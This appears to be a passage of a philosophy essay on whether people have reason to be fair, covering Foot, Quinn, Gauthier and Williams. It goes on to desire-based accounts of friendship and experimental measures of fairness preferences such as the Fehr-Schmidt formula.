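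Philosophers have often misunderstood this comparison. Foot still held that facts about human good and harm, not conventions, determine what counts as right. She was also only partly a neo-Humean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she still believed that everyone has reason to look after their own interests, whether or not they want to. Only the reasons to be moral depended on a person's wants. She later found this combination hard to defend.

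### The farm boy's choice

Foot's last published essay, *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), discusses a letter that a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents on 3 February 1944. The authorities had condemned him and a friend to death for refusing to sign up for the SS. "Both of us would rather die than stain our consciences", he wrote, adding that he knew what the SS had to do.

Foot thought the boy's choice was rational, and asked which theory of practical reason could explain why. One theory explains every rational decision by the person's present desires. The boy did say that he would rather die than join, but Foot saw only two ways for a desire theorist to use this remark, and rejected both. The theorist could treat whatever a person chooses as rational, but that makes the theory empty. Or the theorist could suppose that the boy no longer wanted to live and no longer feared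 hanging, which is quite unrealistic.

This doesn't seem to follow, because one desire can outweigh another without removing it. Ruth still wants the overtime pay when she goes to dinner with her friend. The boy may have been terrified of death and still have wanted even more to take no part in what the SS did. This doesn't make every choice rational, because people can act against their preferences if a preference is a considered judgement and not just a disposition to choose, although the boy didn't act against his.

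So a neo-Humean can say that the boy who refused to join the SS chose rationally. But suppose another boy in the village knew just as much about the SS, cared less about its victims, and joined to save his life. By the same standard, he chose rationally too, and refusing would have been irrational. The real difficulty that Foot's example raises for the theory is that a neo-Humean can admire the first boy and condemn the second, but can't say that the second ignored a reason the first recognised.

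A theory based on self-interest does no better. It counts a person's future happiness even if he doesn't care about it now, so remorse and the loss of a capacity for innocent pleasures can count against joining. Foot accepted that these harms are real, but objected that people who appeal to them tend to assume that wickedness never benefits the wicked, which is a question of fact. Quinn repeats her example of Gustav Wagner, once deputy commander of a Nazi death camp, which suggests that it sometimes does. Wagner was 68 when the authorities caught him, and reportedly said that he had thoroughly enjoyed Brazil and hadn't thought about the past. The farm boy would die if he refused to join, so he would have no future in which to benefit from a clear conscience.

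### Testing rationality by morality

Foot credited her friend Warren Quinn with showing her a way out. Philosophers had usually begun with a theory of rationality and then tried to show that just actions satisfied it, however much they cost. Quinn asked why we should think practical rationality so important if it could permit disgraceful actions. We can set out his argument, as Foot presents it, in four steps:

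1. Practical rationality is the master virtue, the excellence with the most authority over how we act and live.
2. An excellence with that authority would not permit or require shameful actions.
3. If the neo-Humean theory were true, practical rationality would sometimes permit or require shameful actions, namely when they best satisfied a person's wants.
4. So the neo-Humean theory is false.

Quinn aimed the argument at theories based on desire or self-interest. Foot saw that it applied to any theory of rationality with the same implication. If a theory casts doubt on whether the farm boy's refusal was rational, we should reject the theory and keep our judgement of the refusal.

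She warned against reading this as the old claim that moral considerations always override others. A promise, for example, gives someone a reason to act, but not always a conclusive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view that a soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself. A person might also break a trivial promise to take an unexpected chance to fulfil a long-cherished desire. Quinn's argument concerns actions that are shameful once we have taken everything into account.

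A neo-Humean will probably deny that rationality has the authority Quinn gives it. Voorhoeve (2009) put this reply to Foot in an interview, *The Grammar of Goodness*. On this view, a more limited kind of rationality, the consistent pursuit of what one cares about, plainly matters to a person because the ends are her own. Voorhoeve asked what good it does to call a cool, calculating man irrational if the man will never care about morality. Foot conceded that "irrational" might not be quite the right word, but insisted that the man fails to recognise something that is a reason.

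She then asked him about a young smoker who doesn't care that he may get lung cancer in twenty years, and who might care about being well dressed at forty but not about his health at that age. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the smoker fails to recognise something he should, and Foot asked where that "should" came from. It can't come from what the smoker cares about. But if we may criticise him for ignoring a reason unconnected with his present concerns, it is hard to explain why we may not criticise Martin on the same grounds. Foot challenged Voorhoeve to find a basis for practical rationality that includes prudence but leaves out justice and charity.

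Her challenge also counts against her own 1972 position, which was that self-interest gives everyone reasons but morality gives them only to those who care. A strict neo-Humean can answer it by accepting that the smoker isn't irrational either, provided that he understands the risk and has no present want that smoking frustrates. This view is consistent, but few people will find it easy to believe, and it doesn't describe what we ordinarily mean when we call someone foolish.

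Foot also had to explain what makes something a reason if wants don't. In her book *Natural Goodness* (2001), she appealed to what human beings need. An owl needs good night vision, so an owl without it has a defect. Similarly, people need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so someone who sees no reason to keep his promises has a defect of the will.

Critics have asked why anyone should care about being a good specimen of his species. A land mine that fails to explode is defective, but we may be glad that it failed. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, answer that this question confuses a reason for acting with the explanation of why it is a reason. If someone helped me get a job, her help is my reason to thank her. Facts about human life may explain why it is a reason, but I don't have to think about those facts or want to be a good human being.

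This removes one objection, but leaves open why facts about a species should determine what counts as a reason. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, imagines a male cheetah that hunts for his pregnant mate, which male cheetahs don't do. He would be unusual, but it is hard to believe anything would be wrong with him. Foot's defenders reply that she never meant to derive morality from neutral biology, and that our idea of what humans need already includes a view of what makes a good human life. If so, a neo-Humean can dispute that view as readily as the claim that everyone has reason to be fair.

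### Can a bare want give a reason?

Some critics think wants are a poor source of reasons even when nothing immoral is at stake. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe, who had a strong influence on Foot, imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. We ask what he wants it for, or what is good about having it, and he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought we wouldn't understand him. On her view, to want something is to see it as desirable in some respect, and he hasn't said what that respect is. If she was right, desires can't be the foundation of practical reason, because each desire already depends on a thought about what is good.

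Quinn gives a similar example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios, without caring whether they are tuned to a station. This disposition doesn't seem to give him even a weak reason to turn one on. Quinn concluded that a want can make an action reasonable only if the person sees something good about what he wants, and that theories based on wants alone leave this out.

Lenman thinks Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud gets much of its force from the grammar of "want". If I say in a restaurant that I want a fish, I mean to eat one, and if I say it on a river bank with a rod in my hand, I mean to catch one. Listeners fill in the rest because they know what people usually want. They can't do this when someone says he wants a saucer of mud, so they don't know what he is asking for. But if he says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, they know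 exactly what he wants. They can understand this request even if they can't see why anyone would make it, just as they could if a passenger asked for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane.

Lenman replies to Quinn that nobody should look for reasons in an isolated desire. A man who turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music also wants some pleasure in his life, knows that he would regret a life without it, and would not like other people to find him joyless. His other desires explain why wanting to turn on the radio looks reasonable. Lenman suggests that reasons emerge from large, stable patterns of desire like this one, and that a creature with only one desire would never form the idea of a reason.

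Smithies and Weiss take a position between the two. They argue that a desire gives someone a reason only insofar as it is a disposition to feel attracted to something or averse to its absence. The radio man has no such feelings, so he has no reason to turn on radios. This view resembles Heathwood's proposal that only genuine attraction bears on welfare. It lets a desire theorist exclude the radio man without first deciding what is worth wanting.

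Both replies defend the idea that reasons depend on desires against these odd cases, but neither helps with Martin. He finds extra sleep attractive, and wanting it fits well with his other desires. A cruel man can find what he wants just as attractive, and his desires can fit together just as well. We therefore learn less about fairness from strange wants than we might expect, because the wants that lead people to treat others unfairly are usually ordinary.

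Alasdair MacIntyre's criticism does apply to ordinary wants. Kraut's review of MacIntyre's 2016 book, *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, describes his view that people do well only if they act on desires for things they have good reason to desire. Those are the things that contribute to human flourishing, which MacIntyre understands as the development of our powers. He therefore thinks that schools shouldn't turn out "autonomous preference maximizers". A good education gives students a sense of the ends they ought to have, which may differ from the ends that others try to impose on them. Much of what people need to flourish also consists of common goods, which they can achieve only with others in a family, a school or a workplace. On this account, Martin mistakes his own good when he treats the ward as merely a place where he earns money and loses sleep.

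But if MacIntyre means that being fair makes Martin's own life better, he has to explain how. Kraut finds the book unclear on this. When MacIntyre writes that teachers achieve their good by making their students' good their overriding concern, he may mean only that such teachers serve their students well. Someone who thinks that good teachers sometimes lose by doing so can accept that. If he means that the teachers themselves always benefit, he needs an argument for it, and Foot had tried that kind of argument in 1959 and later abandoned it.

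Brecher (1997), in *Getting What You Want*, makes a similar complaint about a whole political culture. He argues that people in consumer societies assume that getting what they want is their natural goal and usually a good one, so they treat the fact that people want something, whether pornography or marriage, as enough to justify it. Brecher blames an Anglo-American liberal picture of the individual as a "wanting thing", and argues that liberals who accept it can't justify any moral demand. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a want as a justification, but a neo-Humean doesn't have to do that. She can hold that Martin acts rationally in cheating, but that he treats his colleagues badly and they should stop him.

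### What it means to call fairness contingent

Critics often say that the neo-Humean reduces fairness to a contingent want, something people merely happen to care about. That phrase can mean several things, some much more damaging to the neo-Humean view than others.

The neo-Humean view allows that someone can have a basic want to treat others fairly, so it doesn't imply, as the question may suggest, that fair people want fairness only as a means, for instance to keep a good reputation. Foot made this point in 1972 against Kant, who thought that people who don't act from respect for the moral law act for their own pleasure or happiness. She replied that a person may simply care about the suffering of others and want to help. Charitable people aim at the good of others, she wrote, so their acts don't further it by accident, in the way an honest act may happen to advance someone's career. She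 admitted that justice was harder to explain because, unlike charity, it has no single aim. But a person may act justly because he loves truth and liberty and wants everyone to receive a certain minimum of respect. He may be honest, even when he expects no good to come of it, because he wants to live openly with his neighbours.

Or the critic may mean that such a want could easily disappear. The neo-Humean view doesn't imply this either. How firmly people hold to fairness depends on their upbringing and character, and a want that reason doesn't require can last a lifetime. Foot's example was the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War. The city's people could hold off the German army only because their fellow citizens happened to share their devotion to the city, and this thought did not seem to trouble them. She suggested that we might think of ourselves in the same way, as volunteers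 who have banded together to fight for liberty and justice.

A neo-Humean has to accept the remaining sense, in which a person could lack the want without making any error of reason. But this is not clearly a defect. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, quotes Alan Goldman's remark that his wife and children would be repelled if they thought he provided for them mainly because he saw it as rational. Something similar is true of friendship, and perhaps of fairness. If Ruth shares the night shifts because she cares about treating her colleagues fairly, it is hard to see what she would gain from a proof that reason requires her to care.

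Still, Goldman's remark is about what motivates people who already care. Foot's later view doesn't require anyone to be fair *because* it is rational. The farm boy refused to join because of what the SS did, and he could have had a conclusive reason to refuse without thinking about rationality. The demand that everyone have reason to be fair matters mostly for people like Martin, who don't care.

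### Can cheats be shown that fairness pays?

One response to such people is that fairness serves the wants they already have. The most ambitious attempt to show this is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Quinn calls the clearest and least technical recent statement of neo-Humean rationality. Gauthier thought that value depends on a person's preferences, which we can criticise only for being incoherent or badly informed. He still argued that a rational person would keep fair agreements even when she could gain by breaking them.

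Suppose you and another person agree to help each other move house. Each of you gets a benefit of 2 if you both keep the agreement and 1 if you make no agreement. If one of you accepts help and then doesn't help in return, that person gets 3 and the other gets 0. Once you have been helped, you do better by staying at home. But if everyone can foresee this, nobody will agree to help you.

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. Fair dealers keep agreements with anyone they expect to do the same, and make none with anyone else. Cheats break agreements whenever it pays. Suppose people meet at random and half of them are fair dealers. Two fair dealers recognise each other 60 per cent of the time, and a cheat manages to deceive a fair dealer 10 per cent of the time. In every other meeting there is no agreement, and each person gets 1. The average results are:

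Fair dealer: 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.25

Cheat: 0.5 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.10

Fair dealers do better than cheats because they get the benefits of cooperation, which cheats usually miss. If you wanted only these benefits and could choose which kind of person to be, you should choose to be a fair dealer.

But the result depends on how well people can recognise one another. If cheats succeed 30 per cent of the time, fair dealers average 1.15 and cheats 1.30. Let p be the chance that two fair dealers recognise each other, q the chance that a cheat deceives a fair dealer, and r the proportion of fair dealers. With these benefits, fair dealers do better than cheats only if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. When half the population are fair dealers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats deceive them. The required ratio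 rises as fair dealers become rarer. Martin's colleagues have no idea that he is altering the rota, so the argument gives him little reason to stop.

It also isn't obvious that Martin should act fairly on a particular night just because being a fair person benefits him in general. Foot's early argument about the disposition to be just had the same weakness. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when a particular act leaves the agent worse off. Quinn observes that Gauthier therefore isn't a complete neo-Humean, since he allows the keeping of agreements to limit the pursuit of one's wants. Someone who judges each action by how well it satisfies the agent's wants will still tell Martin to cheat.

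An argument from mutual advantage also gives the strong no reason to deal fairly with people too weak to help or harm them. The victims of the SS could do nothing for the farm boy, and he owed them no return for past favours. Gauthier explains why it is often in our interest to be fair to colleagues and trading partners, but not why the farm boy was right to refuse.

### What we can say to someone who doesn't care

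Bernard Williams thought we shouldn't expect to find a reason to be fair that applies to everyone. In a paper reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. Such reasons are "internal" because they depend on the person's own outlook. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. The man has no reason to drink it, since he wouldn't want to if he knew the facts. Besides correcting mistakes and finding means to an end, deliberation can involve imagining what something would be like, or discovering that one cares about something more than one had realised. Williams also counted loyalties, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things as motives, along with simple desires.

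On this view Martin may have a reason to be fair without knowing it. Perhaps he would mind if he vividly imagined an exhausted colleague covering his share of the nights. But if no amount of sound reflection would move him, Williams would say that he has no reason to share the shifts. We could still call him selfish or dishonest. Williams challenged his opponents to explain what we would add by saying that such a man has a reason to be fair, apart from repeating that we want him to be or that it would be better if he were.

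Lenman thinks that Foot never answered this. He agrees with half of her later view, that there is no neutral idea of rationality from which we could work out what reason requires before asking whether morality satisfies it. When we say what people have reason to do, we partly express moral commitments that we share. But he denies that this makes those commitments any less contingent. He imagines a gangster called Al who feels no concern at all for other people, and so isn't torn between his own interests and his duties. From our point of view Al has every reason to stop, and Lenman sees no cause to lose confidence in that point of view, but nothing we say about reasons need motivate Al.

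Foot didn't think a reason had to appeal to a person's desires. In a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote, she allows that we may be unable to appeal to a sceptic's desires, but denies that this supports a theory of practical reasoning that includes only reasons that appeal to them. People often fail to respond to good reasons. If someone ignores strong evidence because he can't be bothered to think, the evidence is still a reason for him to change his mind. Foot's opponents can reply that such a person usually has some interest in believing what is true, whereas Al may have no interest that fairness would serve.

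Both sides can admire the farm boy, condemn Al, and accept that people value fairness for its own sake and hold to it even when that requires great sacrifice. They disagree about whether Al makes a mistake. Quinn's argument shows that a neo-Humean can't both let wants determine what is rational and treat rationality as the final authority on how to live, unless she is willing to say that people sometimes ought to act shamefully. She can deny that rationality has this authority, as Foot in effect did in 1972, and say that Al is rational but wicked. Anyone who finds that answer too weak has to explain how someone can have a reason that no sound reasoning would lead him to act on. Foot's appeal to human needs will satisfy mainly people who already think this is possible.

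## Is friendship good because people want it?

Almost everyone wants friends. Desire theorists hold that friendship is good for people because they want it, while critics hold that people want it because it is good. A 1976 example from the philosopher Michael Stocker helps to separate these claims, although he designed it to criticise other theories.

You are in hospital, recovering from a long illness, bored and restless. A man you know travels across the city to visit you again. You thank him warmly and tell him what a good friend he is. He protests that he only tries to do his duty, and at first you take this for modesty. As you talk, you realise that he meant it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more, and not because of you or your friendship.

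In *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, the French translation of his paper, Stocker (2008) says that this visit lacks moral worth because the visitor's motive has nothing essential to do with you. He was criticising theories that justify such visits by duty or the general good. Anyone motivated by duty or the general good would miss out on friendship, so people who accept these theories have to keep their motives separate from their justifications. In *Schizophrenia and the Virtues of Self-Effacement*, Barry (2016) calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people sometimes ought not to act from the considerations that justify their actions.

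The visitor might instead say that he has had a preference for visiting you since Tuesday and came to satisfy it. This is no better than visiting out of duty, and may be worse. If a trip to the cinema would have satisfied an equally strong preference, it would have served his purpose just as well. Stocker makes the same complaint about egoists who pursue love for the pleasure it brings. Other people matter to them only for their effects, so anything with the same effects could replace a friend.

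### Wanting in the background

A desire theorist needn't think that friends behave like this visitor. Pettit and Smith (1990), in *Backgrounding Desire*, grant that a desire is always present when someone acts, but deny that the agent always thinks about it. People can act on desires without noticing them, just as they act on beliefs without noticing them. Ruth visits her old friend in hospital because she wants him to be less miserable, but she is thinking that he is bored, that he likes cards, and that his sister can't come until Sunday. Her desire is in the background, whereas the visitor who came to satisfy his preference has put his in the foreground.

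We can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the desire went away. If the visitor only cares about having no unsatisfied preferences, losing the desire to visit would suit him as well as making the journey. It wouldn't suit Ruth, because her friend would still be lying there bored.

So Stocker's example neither refutes the desire theory nor favours its critics. You would be just as disappointed by a visitor who explained that he came because friendship is an intrinsic good and he wished to take part in it. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, observes that a true friend who sees you in pain mainly wants to relieve the pain. If she were motivated mainly by thoughts about her own friendship, she would to that extent be lacking as a friend.

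Barry discusses a similar example from Simon Keller. Three people in a hut each invite in a family struggling to put up a tent in a storm. Arthur does it because the family are cold and tired, Benjamin because a generous person would, and Christine because a virtuous person would. Arthur seems the most generous, though he is the only one not thinking about virtue. Keller concludes that theories based on virtue are self-effacing too. Barry replies that Benjamin isn't divided against himself, because wanting to be generous means wanting to respond directly to other people's needs, as Arthur does.

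Stocker thought it was hard to live with a justification that one has to avoid thinking about. He wrote that someone who believes love needs a justification beyond itself can carry on loving only through something like self-deception. This seems too strong. Ruth could believe, when she thinks about philosophy, that her friend's company is good for her because she wants it, and still visit him for his sake. But she would have to accept that his company is good for her only while she wants it. How serious this is depends on what people want when they want a friend.

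### False friends and betrayed friends

Scanlon gives an example like that of the deceived businessman, in which a man mistakes artful deceivers for devoted friends. Scanlon accepts that desire theories can explain why this makes the man's life worse, but the explanation depends on the man wanting real friends. If he wants only cheerful company and wouldn't mind learning that his companions had been acting, a desire theorist has to say that the deception doesn't make his life worse. Some people will accept this, but others will think that he is missing something important that he doesn't know enough to want.

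Betrayal raises a different problem. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argued that someone who values friendship thinks she has reasons, "first and foremost", to be a good friend, which involves being loyal, caring about her friends' interests and spending time with them. She may also want more friendship in the world, but this matters less. If she betrayed a friend to make several new ones, or so that other people could have more friends, we wouldn't say this showed how much she valued friendship.

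A desire theorist can explain Ruth's loyalty by describing her desire more exactly: she wants not to betray this particular man, rather than to have as much friendship as possible. But the theorist still has to weigh that desire against others. Suppose it has strength 8, and that by betraying him Ruth could gain two new friends, each of whom she wants with strength 5. Loyalty gives 8 − 10 = −2 and betrayal gives 10 − 8 = 2, so betrayal would be better for her. The theorist can reply that a real friend's desire would be much stronger than 8, or that Ruth also wants not to be treacherous. That is probably true of Ruth, but not of a man who simply wants as many friends as he can get. A theorist who relies only on wants can't say that he makes a mistake when he trades one friend for two.

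### Hurka's defence of promoting friendship

Hurka thinks that Scanlon's example fails, though not because the value of friendship comes from desire. Scanlon used it against what he called the teleological view of value, which holds that only states of affairs have value and that the only response value calls for is to promote it, by bringing good things about or keeping them in existence. Someone who holds this view needn't be impartial, since she may think that some states of affairs are better from her own point of view than from other people's. She can also accept moral constraints, such as a rule against lying, that sometimes forbid her to bring about the best result. Hurka argues that she can therefore agree with everything Scanlon says about friendship.

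Hurka's account starts with G. E. Moore's idea that loving something good is itself good. A friend's happiness, knowledge and achievements are good, so wanting them, working for them and taking pleasure in them are good too. Hurka calls friendship a higher-level good because it consists mainly of such attitudes to other goods. Two people who only find each other funny and like spending time together don't have the full value of friendship, because they can do both without caring how the other's life goes.

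Hurka adds that a friend's happiness has more value from my point of view than a stranger's does. It has more value because of our history together, in which we have done good to each other or to other people, and perhaps suffered together. He appeals to this history rather than to the friendship itself because friendship is what he is trying to explain. Two people who had only read about each other in a newspaper might come to care about each other more than about anyone else, but we wouldn't call them friends.

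Finally, caring about a good thing is always less valuable than the thing itself. Moore thought that a world containing one person's pain and another's compassion for it was worse than a world with neither. Similarly, Ruth's wish for her friend's happiness is good, but his happiness is better. Hurka suggests that an attitude might have a fixed fraction of its object's value, say a quarter.

We can use this fraction to see how the account deals with betrayal. Suppose a certain amount of happiness is worth 4 if a stranger has it. From Ruth's point of view, it is worth 8 if her friend has it, because their shared history doubles its value. Ruth could sacrifice her friend's happiness so that four strangers become two pairs of friends. Each of the four would then care about one other person's happiness, and each of these attitudes is worth a quarter of 4, which is 1. The two new friendships are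 therefore worth 4 in total, half of what her friend would lose, so Ruth should stay loyal even if all she does is promote value.

The account also has limits on these figures, because five new friendships would be worth 10, which is more than her friend's loss. The new friends would presumably make each other happier as well, so in practice fewer than five might be enough. Hurka accepts that the priority is not absolute, and thinks it reasonable to give up a slight increase in a friend's happiness to encourage valuable friendships among others. If Ruth would have to lie to her friend or cheat him, Hurka can add a constraint against doing so, and say that it is worse to wrong a friend than a stranger. But on the teleological view this constraint has to be a separate part of morality, because it can't come from the value of friendship or of anything else.

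One might also object that Hurka connects friendship and its reasons in the wrong way. Scanlon writes as if people have reasons to be loyal because friendship is valuable, whereas on Hurka's account the friend's happiness matters first and friendship is the right response to it. Hurka thinks this is an advantage, because someone who had to work out from the value of her friendship that she should relieve her friend's pain would be self-indulgent. The connection is still close, since nobody can value a friendship she actually has without caring about the friend.

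Hurka leaves open whether the teleological view is true. Some people think it would be wrong to destroy one friendship between strangers to create several others, because we should respect friendship as well as promote it. He allows that they may be right, but doesn't think we can find out by studying friendship. If friendship consists in responding well to other values, we need to know how to respond to those values before we can say what a good friend does.

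Desires play a large part in Hurka's account of friendship, since wanting a friend to be happy is one of the attitudes that make up friendship. Friends can want each other's happiness without thinking of it as good. But Hurka thinks these desires are good because they are fitting responses to something already good. A desire theorist could accept nearly all of his description of what friends want and do, and would reject only this explanation of why it is good.

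### What a friend won't sell

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people who would consider exchanging a friend for money are not capable of having friends. He thought that friendship is neither better nor worse than any amount of money, nor equally good, and that refusing to compare the two is part of being a friend.

This has to be compatible with ordinary choices. Ruth weighed dinner with her friend against the pay for an overtime shift, and she could have chosen the shift without being a bad friend, because she was putting a price on an evening rather than on the friendship. It would be different if a stranger offered her £10,000 never to speak to her friend again and she asked for time to think it over. Stocker worries similarly about someone who often checks whether another relationship would be better than the one he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's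 entry on friendship asks whether it is permissible to "trade up" when someone new comes along. Hurka thinks that people can reasonably leave an unsatisfactory relationship in the hope of a much better one. If so, friends don't have to rule out ever leaving, but they can't constantly check whether someone else would be better.

A utility function can represent a person's wants only if she can rank every pair of options, so refusing to compare is a problem for anyone who uses one. A desire theorist could drop this requirement and say that Ruth has no preference between her friend and the money, but would then need another way to explain why Ruth refuses the money so firmly. An observer who saw only her choice would conclude that she ranks the friendship above £10,000, and might offer her £20,000 instead.

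Alternatively, the desire theorist can say that Ruth wants a friendship that isn't for sale, and that she refuses to discuss a price because even discussing one would spoil what she has. This fits her behaviour well. A critic will ask why she wants friendship in this form, and will answer that friendship has no other form. The theorist can accept that answer, since it explains what friendship is, not why it is good. But the theorist can't criticise someone who would happily settle for companions he would sell at the right price.

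### What a friend would do

Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) distinguishes friendship from the favour that friends show each other. A fair-weather friend may do everything for you that a real friend does, as long as your circumstances never change. But a real friend would still help if you lost your money or if helping became a nuisance. He needn't help if you don't need it or if he has a more urgent reason to be somewhere else.

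We care about what a friend would do even in circumstances that will almost certainly never arise. Pettit (2018), in *Defending The Robust Demands of the Good*, explains why by comparing two kinds of protection. We are happy to have a vaccination because it makes an illness less likely, and a low probability of harm is the most we can expect with natural threats. But we want the law to protect us from other people even when they wish us well, because otherwise we would depend on their continued goodwill. A friend's loyalty gives us some of this security, because he doesn't work out each time whether he would do better by letting us down.

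Benjamin Ferguson objected that people often value love even though it makes them more vulnerable overall. Pettit agrees that love can have this effect, but he was trying to explain why favour must be secure to count as friendship, not why we value friendship. He thinks we generally cherish friendship for its own sake.

A desire theorist can easily include this security in what people want. Ruth wants a friend who would stand by her, and she doesn't have one if her friend would abandon her as soon as she fell ill, even if Ruth never falls ill. But Hurley's review of *The Robust Demands of the Good* gives a reason to think that this security isn't enough for friendship. Suppose someone permanently conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour you whatever happened. The stranger might be more reliable than any of your friends, and you might be glad of his help, but he wouldn't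 be your friend. Hurley suggests that friendship also needs mutual care, trust and intimacy.

The theorist can add these to the desire too. By this stage, though, she needs a good understanding of friendship to say what Ruth wants, and she got it by asking what makes a friendship real or valuable, not by asking Ruth. This doesn't make the theory circular, since one can describe a thing in detail without assuming that it is good. But the description makes it tempting to think that the features it lists, such as care and trust, are what make friendship worth wanting.

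Ruth's loyalty raises a further difficulty. Pettit requires a friend to have a disposition that would hold if circumstances were different, but it need not last forever. Ruth's background desire for her friend's good can meet this requirement, as long as it doesn't depend on his being rich or amusing. If the desire simply faded during his illness, a desire theorist could call her fickle, but if her reasons depend on what she wants, she would also have lost her friendship-based reason to visit him.

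### A pill that removes the desire for friends

Suppose Ruth can take a pill that would painlessly remove all her desire for friends. She wouldn't feel lonely afterwards or miss anyone, and her other desires would stay the same. Should she take it?

If a good life is one with a high total of satisfied desires, whether she should take the pill depends on how well her friendships are going. Suppose that over the coming years they would satisfy desires with a total strength of 10 and frustrate others, such as a wish to see her friend more often, with a total strength of 3. The pill would replace this balance of 7 with 0, so she should refuse it. But if she would then spend her free evenings satisfying other desires with a total strength of 9, she should take it. Lukas, who also counts past desires, could add that the pill would frustrate her earlier desire to keep her friend for life, which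 might change the result, but only if that desire was strong enough.

The theory has a more troubling implication for Peter, who badly wants friends and has never been able to make any. If his desire has strength 8, his balance is −8, and the pill would raise it to 0. The theory therefore implies that he should take the pill unless he has a good chance of finding a friend. Many people would see the pill as a last resort and would much rather help him to meet someone. A desire theorist can agree that a friend would be better, since that would raise his balance to +8, but she has to say that the pill would give him half of that improvement.

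A neo-Humean who bases reasons on a person's present wants comes closer to the usual view. Peter wants a friend, and the pill won't get him one. He may also want to stop feeling lonely, which is a different want and gives him some reason to take the pill. Ruth has a strong reason to refuse it, because she wants to go on seeing her friend. Only someone who cares about his desires more than their objects, like the visitor who came to satisfy his preference, would think that losing a desire was as good as fulfilling it. The difficulty for this neo-Humean is that once the pill had worked on Ruth, she would have no want that gave her a reason to take an antidote.

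In *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) takes a position between the two sides. She adapts letters by Vincent van Gogh into a letter to an advice columnist, in which a poor painter asks whether to give up art for a regular job. The painter says he doesn't care about comfort, money or fame, and Manne thinks it would be strange to count comfort as a reason for him to stop painting. On her view, a person's self-interested reasons come from things that are objectively worth having, but only if the person wants them. Desires don't create these reasons, so a foolish desire doesn't give anyone a reason to do something foolish.

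On this view, Ruth has a reason to refuse the pill because friendship is valuable, not because she wants it. Once she has taken the pill, her lack of desire cancels that reason, and she has no self-interested reason to take the antidote. But Manne, like Williams, also counts what a person could come to want through sound deliberation. If Ruth could come to want friends again by remembering what her friendships had been like, she would still have the reason, so the pill would have to change her very deeply to remove it.

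Scanlon's account of loyalty suggests an objection to the pill that has little to do with Ruth's welfare. Her friend is relying on her, and making herself stop caring about him would be a way of abandoning him, however painless the method. Raz could add that someone who seriously considers the pill because it would free up her evenings is already treating her friend as replaceable. If Ruth kept the pill in case her friend became a burden, she would be a fair-weather friend by Pettit's standard, even if she never took it.

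Pettit's account gives less guidance to Peter, who has no friend to let down. Pettit compares the value of a friend's loyalty to that of keeping a promise. It is good to keep promises, but it doesn't follow that it was good to make them. Likewise, the value of loyalty between friends doesn't by itself show that Peter needs a friend. Pettit does think such attachments are indispensable to a life worth living, but he assumes this without argument.

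On Hurka's account, Ruth has two reasons to refuse the pill. Her friend would be less happy without her, and her concern for him, which is good in itself, would disappear. But his happiness matters more than her concern for it. Hurka admires Sydney Carton in *A Tale of Two Cities*, who goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves, giving up any chance of her love to make her happy. Likewise, if Ruth could save her friend's life only by taking the pill, then on Hurka's account she should take it. A desire theorist might well agree, because if Ruth's desire is really about her friend, she wants him to live more than she wants to go on wanting his company.

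Most of the views therefore agree that Ruth should normally refuse the pill, and they disagree more about how well off she would be after taking it. Suppose she has taken it, is perfectly content, and wouldn't want friends again however carefully she thought about it. A theorist who counts only the desires she still has can find nothing missing from her life. On Hurka's account, her life has lost something good. Hurka still has to explain why this is a loss *for her* if it would never matter to her again, and friendship's being good in itself doesn't settle that. But if her old friend is sorry for her, and not only for himself, he must be judging her life by something other than what she now wants.

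## Can fairness be measured as a preference in experiments?

A neo-Humean can accept that many people want to treat others fairly for its own sake. If this is a want like any other, we should be able to measure its strength by what people will give up for it, just as we could measure Ruth's desire to have dinner with her friend by how much overtime pay she would give up. Economists have tried to do this with simple games that people play for real money.

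The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which appeared in 1999. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to make them more equal. If a person receives x dollars and the other player receives y, her utility is:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here max(y − x, 0) is y − x when that is positive, and zero otherwise. So α is her penalty for each dollar by which she has less than the other player, and β is her penalty for each dollar by which she has more. Both are zero for a purely selfish person.

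Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind having less than others at least as much as having more, so β is never greater than α. They also keep β below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer opponent lose $1.25.

Martin, who secretly gives himself fewer night shifts, would have a β close to zero. The formula does not classify a low β as a mistake, so it treats fairness as a taste that some people have and others lack.

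### What the formula predicts

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a way to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. But according to Fehr and Schmidt, most offers are between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, almost none are below 20 per cent, and responders often refuse low offers.

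The formula can explain the refusals. A responder who accepts $2 of the $10 ends up $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her, while refusing is worth 0. She refuses if α is greater than one third. The threshold rises to three quarters for an offer of $3 and to 2 for an offer of $4. If she would refuse $2 but accept $3, her α must lie between one third and three quarters.

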